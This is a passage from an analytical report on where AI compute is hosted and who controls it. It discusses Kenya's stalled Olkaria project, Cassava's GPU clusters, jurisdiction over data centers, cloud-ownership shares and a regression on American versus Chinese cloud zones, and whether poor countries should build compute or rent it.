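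Kenya's electricity demand peaked at about 2.3 gigawatts in early 2025. The first phase would have added around 4% to that, and the full project more than 40%. Olkaria has plenty of underground heat, but its existing plants already supply the national grid, so a large new customer needs new generation or has to take power from other users.

By August 2026 the project was on hold. Africa Confidential attributes the suspension to the gap between the developers' ambitions and the grid's capacity, while allAfrica also mentions policy direction and public interest. In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called it Microsoft's most stalled African project. The new regional head's background is in government relations, which suggests that Microsoft sees the problem as at least partly political.

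The case supports Carnegie's emphasis on power, since Microsoft had capital and customers. But it also fits Lokshin's point about credible power contracts. Carnegie's estimates of construction time start only when a project has its permits and has settled how it will get electricity. A project that never gets that far isn't counted as a delay, so a similar estimate for Kenya based on completed projects would be too optimistic.

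Another developer, Amaco Energy Group, plans a $1.5 billion data center on the Kenyan coast that would run entirely off the grid, with its own power supply, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*. At the estimated cost per megawatt of Huawei's Horinger site, $1.5 billion would pay for about 40 megawatts, before any extra spending on power plants.

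### Cassava's smaller clusters and South Africa's lead

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, has taken a more modest approach. In March 2025 it announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa by June, followed by 12,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over three to four years. These are targets, and fewer chips may be running. Cassava already had data centers in several African countries, including South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria, so it could put some of the chips in existing buildings.

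All 15,000 GPUs would need around 20 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and networking. Spread over five countries, this load is far easier to supply than Olkaria's first 100 megawatts. But if each chip matched an H100, the whole plan would provide only about 1% of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It could serve many African users and train smaller models, but it couldn't compete with the largest American clusters. The Oxford censuses wouldn't count these GPUs because they don't cover Cassava.

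South Africa is the continent's main host of data centers and was the only African country with AI chips in either Oxford census, though its electricity supply has been poor. In 2023, the state power company Eskom imposed rolling blackouts on most days. Data centers can run through blackouts on batteries and generators if they have enough paying customers to cover the cost.

South Africa had customers for data centers early, including large banks and other companies, and Microsoft opened its first African cloud regions there in 2019. So far, South Africa's established market seems to have mattered more than Kenya's geothermal power.

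## What hosting compute gives a country, and who controls it

None of the nine companies in the 2025 Oxford census is South African, so the AI chips it found in South Africa belong to foreign firms. Most other host countries are in the same position. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that hosting compute gives a country some power over AI anyway, because the data centers fall under its laws. But the owners also have to obey their home governments.

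### The argument from territory

The Oxford argument builds on compute governance, the idea of regulating AI through the chips and data centers it needs. A data center that draws megawatts of power is harder to hide than data and algorithms, which are also easy to copy. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, governments could use compute to monitor AI development, direct resources to beneficial projects and enforce restrictions on dangerous ones. The paper warns that some of these tools still need fundamental research, and that badly designed ones could harm privacy or centralize power.

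The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training and running large AI models takes data centers, which have to stand on some country's territory.
2. Every state, even a small one, can enforce its laws more easily at home than abroad.
3. So a country with training chips can shape how developers build models, for example by requiring an audit before a training run. A country with only inference chips can decide which models run in its data centers. A country with neither can do neither.

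Lehdonvirta and colleagues add that rich countries without AI chips may have other options, such as using diplomatic influence or building their own compute, while poor countries have few.

Hosting inference chips seems to add little to a country's power over AI models. The largest models need data centers, but a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to another country. If Brazil forbade a data center in São Paulo to run a certain model, Brazilians could still use that model on a server in the United States. To prevent that, Brazil would have to regulate or block the service, which it could do without hosting any chips. The European Union already has power over foreign developers because they want to sell in its market.

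Training chips give a host more power, but only if developers can't easily go elsewhere. Sweden had one region with A100s in 2023. If it had required audits there, a developer could easily have moved the training run to another country. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, cites this problem as a reason for international coordination. The United States has a much stronger position because it has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, which no other country could replace. Both countries are in the Compute North, so that category is a weak indicator of a host's power.

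Rules for the data centers themselves are easier to enforce, since an operator can't move a finished building. Norway now requires data center operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. It could do this even though it had no AI chips in the 2023 census.

### When the owner answers to another government

Under international law, a state can claim jurisdiction on several grounds, including territory and nationality. Nationality lets a state make rules for its own citizens and companies abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 relies on this ground to let American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever the data is stored. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad.

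*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many data centers such claims could reach. The researchers searched 193 countries outside the United States and found 775 projects in 123 of them. The projects include existing and planned data centers, supercomputers and clouds, with $360 billion of reported investment. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. For each project, the researchers tried to identify the operator, the company that runs the data center or provides the cloud service.

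| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

(The columns don't all add up to 100%, and the Chinese row includes data centers inside China.)

American firms run less than a fifth of the projects but account for almost half of the investment, because their projects tend to be large. Their share of investment is very uncertain because some projects have no known operator. It would be 84% if all the unknown operators were American and 48% if none were. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%.

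The sample may also lean toward American firms. The researchers began by asking an AI search tool about each country's "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies. A deal with Microsoft is easier to find that way than a small local data center. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese projects are probably underrepresented.

They combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. American firms operate data centers that account for 48% of the investment elsewhere, so the US government could have a claim over 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76%, of the world total. This assumes that American firms also run almost half of the capacity in China, which is unlikely. For AI compute, Epoch AI estimates that 72% is in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. If American firms operate 56% of the compute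 elsewhere and none in China, the total is about 82%. Most of the capacity in both totals is in data centers on American soil.

A legal claim to a data center also doesn't guarantee control over it. Richardson and colleagues note that several governments can claim the same data center, and that the outcome depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and international agreements. The CLOUD Act covers access to data but doesn't let the US government license or stop a training run in another country, so using American operators to enforce AI rules abroad would probably take new laws and negotiations with the host countries.

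### Three levels of compute sovereignty

The Oxford team acknowledged in its 2024 paper that the nationality of cloud companies matters and that the study didn't consider it. In their 2025 paper, Hawkins and colleagues divide compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries the data center owners come from, and which countries the chip vendors come from.

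Thirty-three countries have some AI compute. American companies ran 87 of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only 26 of the 132 regions are in the United States, so at least 61 of the American-run regions are in other countries. ITPro quotes the paper's finding that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI data centers run by their own cloud companies. The paper notes that smaller local providers outside its census may also contribute.

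The third level is the most concentrated. Most of the chips come from Nvidia, and Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart of the Oxford data, lists the United States and China as the only countries with domestic suppliers. Even the United States depends on Taiwan, where factories make the vast majority of the chips.

A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, but if a chip vendor stops selling, the chips already in the country keep running, and the shortage grows as they age and break. Local ownership therefore helps a government a good deal if it mainly fears a sudden cutoff, even if every chip is from Nvidia, but much less if it wants to keep up with the leading AI developers, because that takes a constant supply of new chips.

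Large American companies now sell products meant to reduce such worries. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that those from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase domestic control over computing and data, but often just change the form of the dependence. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would go further and shield sensitive work from American and Chinese disclosure laws. Tech Policy Press expects this to raise costs and temporarily weaken capabilities.

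### Why countries host American or Chinese clouds

*Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) compares three explanations for why some countries host mainly American clouds and others mainly Chinese ones. Cloud companies may follow trade. The United States and China may push their companies into other countries and keep each other's out. Or host governments may choose the side that suits their security interests.

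The researchers counted the availability zones of the six largest cloud companies in October 2023. Outside the United States and mainland China, they found 316 zones in 37 countries and territories, 219 of them American and 97 Chinese. These are cloud zones of every kind, with or without AI chips. The preferred model is a logistic regression:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × imports + β₂ × exports + β₃ × cooperation + β₄ × conflict

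Here *p* is the probability that a zone in a given country is American, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. Imports and exports compare the country's trade with the United States to its trade with China. Cooperation is 1 for members of NATO and other formal US allies, −1 for countries in the Chinese-led Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and 0 for the rest. Conflict is 1 if the country has opposed the United States in a militarized dispute since 1990, −1 if it has opposed China, and 0 otherwise. The dispute data end in 2014.

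Countries that import relatively more from the United States have a larger share of American zones. An increase of one standard deviation in imports multiplies the odds that a zone is American by 1.46, while exports have no clear effect. An increase of one standard deviation in conflict multiplies the odds by 0.67. Going from no dispute to a dispute is a change of about two standard deviations, which multiplies the odds by about 0.44. On average, 69% of zones are American. A past dispute with the United States would lower that share to about 50%, and for a formal US ally it would be about 79%.

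Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that trade and the host's own choices explain which countries host American or Chinese data centers better than pressure from the United States or China does. If the two powers used clouds to extend their influence over countries they were in conflict with, one would expect them to have more data centers there, but they have fewer. Taiwan, for instance, imports much more from China than from the United States but hosts only American cloud zones.

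Inferring motives from this pattern is difficult, though. An American company may avoid a hostile country because it fears losing its investment, whatever the host government wants. The study also covers only one point in time, so it can't show what happened to data centers after a dispute.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The preferred model treats the 316 zones as independent, but a company that enters a country usually builds several zones at once. The leftover variation is about 3.4 times what independent zones would produce (a residual deviance of 110 with 32 degrees of freedom). A common rough correction makes the standard errors about 1.9 times larger, and none of the effects would then be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers also fitted a model with a separate term for each country, which gave similar effects that were not significant either.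 They set it aside because there are few data points and the data violate one of the model's assumptions. It seems best to treat the result as a plausible pattern among 37 places.

### Access without hosting

A country can use compute it doesn't host. US export controls on Nvidia's best chips did not by themselves stop Chinese AI developers from renting compute abroad. In 2023, the US government was considering limits on these rentals too. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that such limits would leave Chinese developers with domestic compute and possibly compute in friendly countries. The limits would also affect host countries, because an American-run data center in Southeast Asia could lose its Chinese customers because of a US decision.

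Governments could also order their cloud companies to stop serving a country or a firm. Lehdonvirta and colleagues consider a complete and lasting loss of cloud access very unlikely but potentially very disruptive. An accidental outage at an Amazon data center in Virginia in December 2021 gives some idea of the effects. Mobile banking apps stopped responding and warehouses came to a standstill in the eastern United States.

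However, keeping everything at home also has risks. After Russia's attack in 2022, the Ukrainian government moved its critical registries and services to American clouds, where the danger from American warrants was smaller than the danger from missiles at home.

Poor countries have made little use of foreign clouds so far. The World Bank estimates that in 2023 high-income countries bought 84% of American cloud exports, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2%, and low-income countries close to nothing. The figures cover all cloud services and may leave out what American companies sell from data centers inside the buyer's country. Still, they suggest that the option of renting compute abroad doesn't help much if customers lack money, good internet connections or a use for it.

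Hosting a data center doesn't guarantee local researchers access to its chips. The operator can rent them all to foreign customers unless the government has reserved some capacity for local use.

### What scarce local compute costs

Evidence on how a lack of local compute affects researchers and companies is mostly anecdotal. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, describes a computer science professor in Córdoba, Argentina, who works with outdated chips in a converted classroom. The Kenyan startups Qhala and Amini work at night because renting chips overseas is cheaper then. ITPro mentions a brain drain of developers from countries without AI compute, but gives no numbers.

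These accounts are believable, but they don't show how large the problems are or whether local data centers would solve them. Argentina had a cloud region with V100s in 2023. A university without money to buy new chips may not have money to rent them either, so the professor's problem could be his budget more than his location. Developers also emigrate for higher pay and better jobs, and compute may be a small part of their decision.

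Measuring how a lack of chips harms a country would require data other than the Oxford censuses. Researchers could compare what customers in different countries pay for the same chip and how long they wait for it. To measure emigration, they could track scientists before and after a cluster opens at their university and compare them with similar scientists elsewhere. Until someone does such a study, claims about how many scientists a country loses for lack of chips are guesses.

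### Building compute or renting it

The OECD lists jobs, investment and innovation among the possible benefits of hosting data centers, along with the power to enforce rules and manage access. But a government has to weigh these benefits against other uses of the money. Grigorian's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published by the Center for Global Development in November 2026, argues that high public debt leaves most developing countries little room for expensive AI industrial policies, whose full cost to the budget is often poorly measured. He recommends better governance and a business environment in which companies can put AI to productive use.

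A government that buys chips has to keep them busy. Suppose a chip costs $25,000 and is used for five years. If it runs all the time, each hour of use costs $0.57. This rises to $0.82 at 70% use and $2.85 at 20%, not counting electricity, buildings and staff. A country with a few dozen research groups may struggle to keep a large cluster busy, whereas if it rented, it would pay only for the hours it needed.

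Even a rich country can fail to sustain a national cloud. France's first "sovereign cloud" project began in 2009, never attracted enough customers and closed in 2020. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think national clouds are generally too small to match the largest companies on efficiency, security and research.

Several other organizations favor adoption. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI", meaning affordable tools for specific tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, writes that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries that are not at the technological frontier. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* adds that countries may lose some of their sovereignty by failing to adopt AI.

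This advice seems right for most poor countries, as long as they can still use foreign compute. If that access ends, a country that has built its public services on rented AI loses them just when it has the least bargaining power. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues for a small amount of compute shared by several countries, because without a fallback, the companies and governments that control the compute can ignore a country's rules when those rules matter most.

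Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* cites a count of 103 capabilities that a government might want for AI, far more than any treasury can fund. It advises governments to spend on bargaining power, which comes from supplying something that others can't easily do without. A small national cluster doesn't provide bargaining power because no foreign company depends on it. It serves as insurance, so it only has to be large enough to keep essential services running, which takes inference chips and far less money than training a leading model.

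Sharing the cluster would spread the cost and leave fewer chips idle. The UN's advisory body on AI has called for a similar arrangement, "federated access" to compute. But joint projects are hard to run. Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative, has struggled partly because its member countries have different economic and security interests. African countries that shared a cluster would have to agree in advance on who gets to use the chips in a crisis, and the country hosting the cluster could break the agreement most easily.
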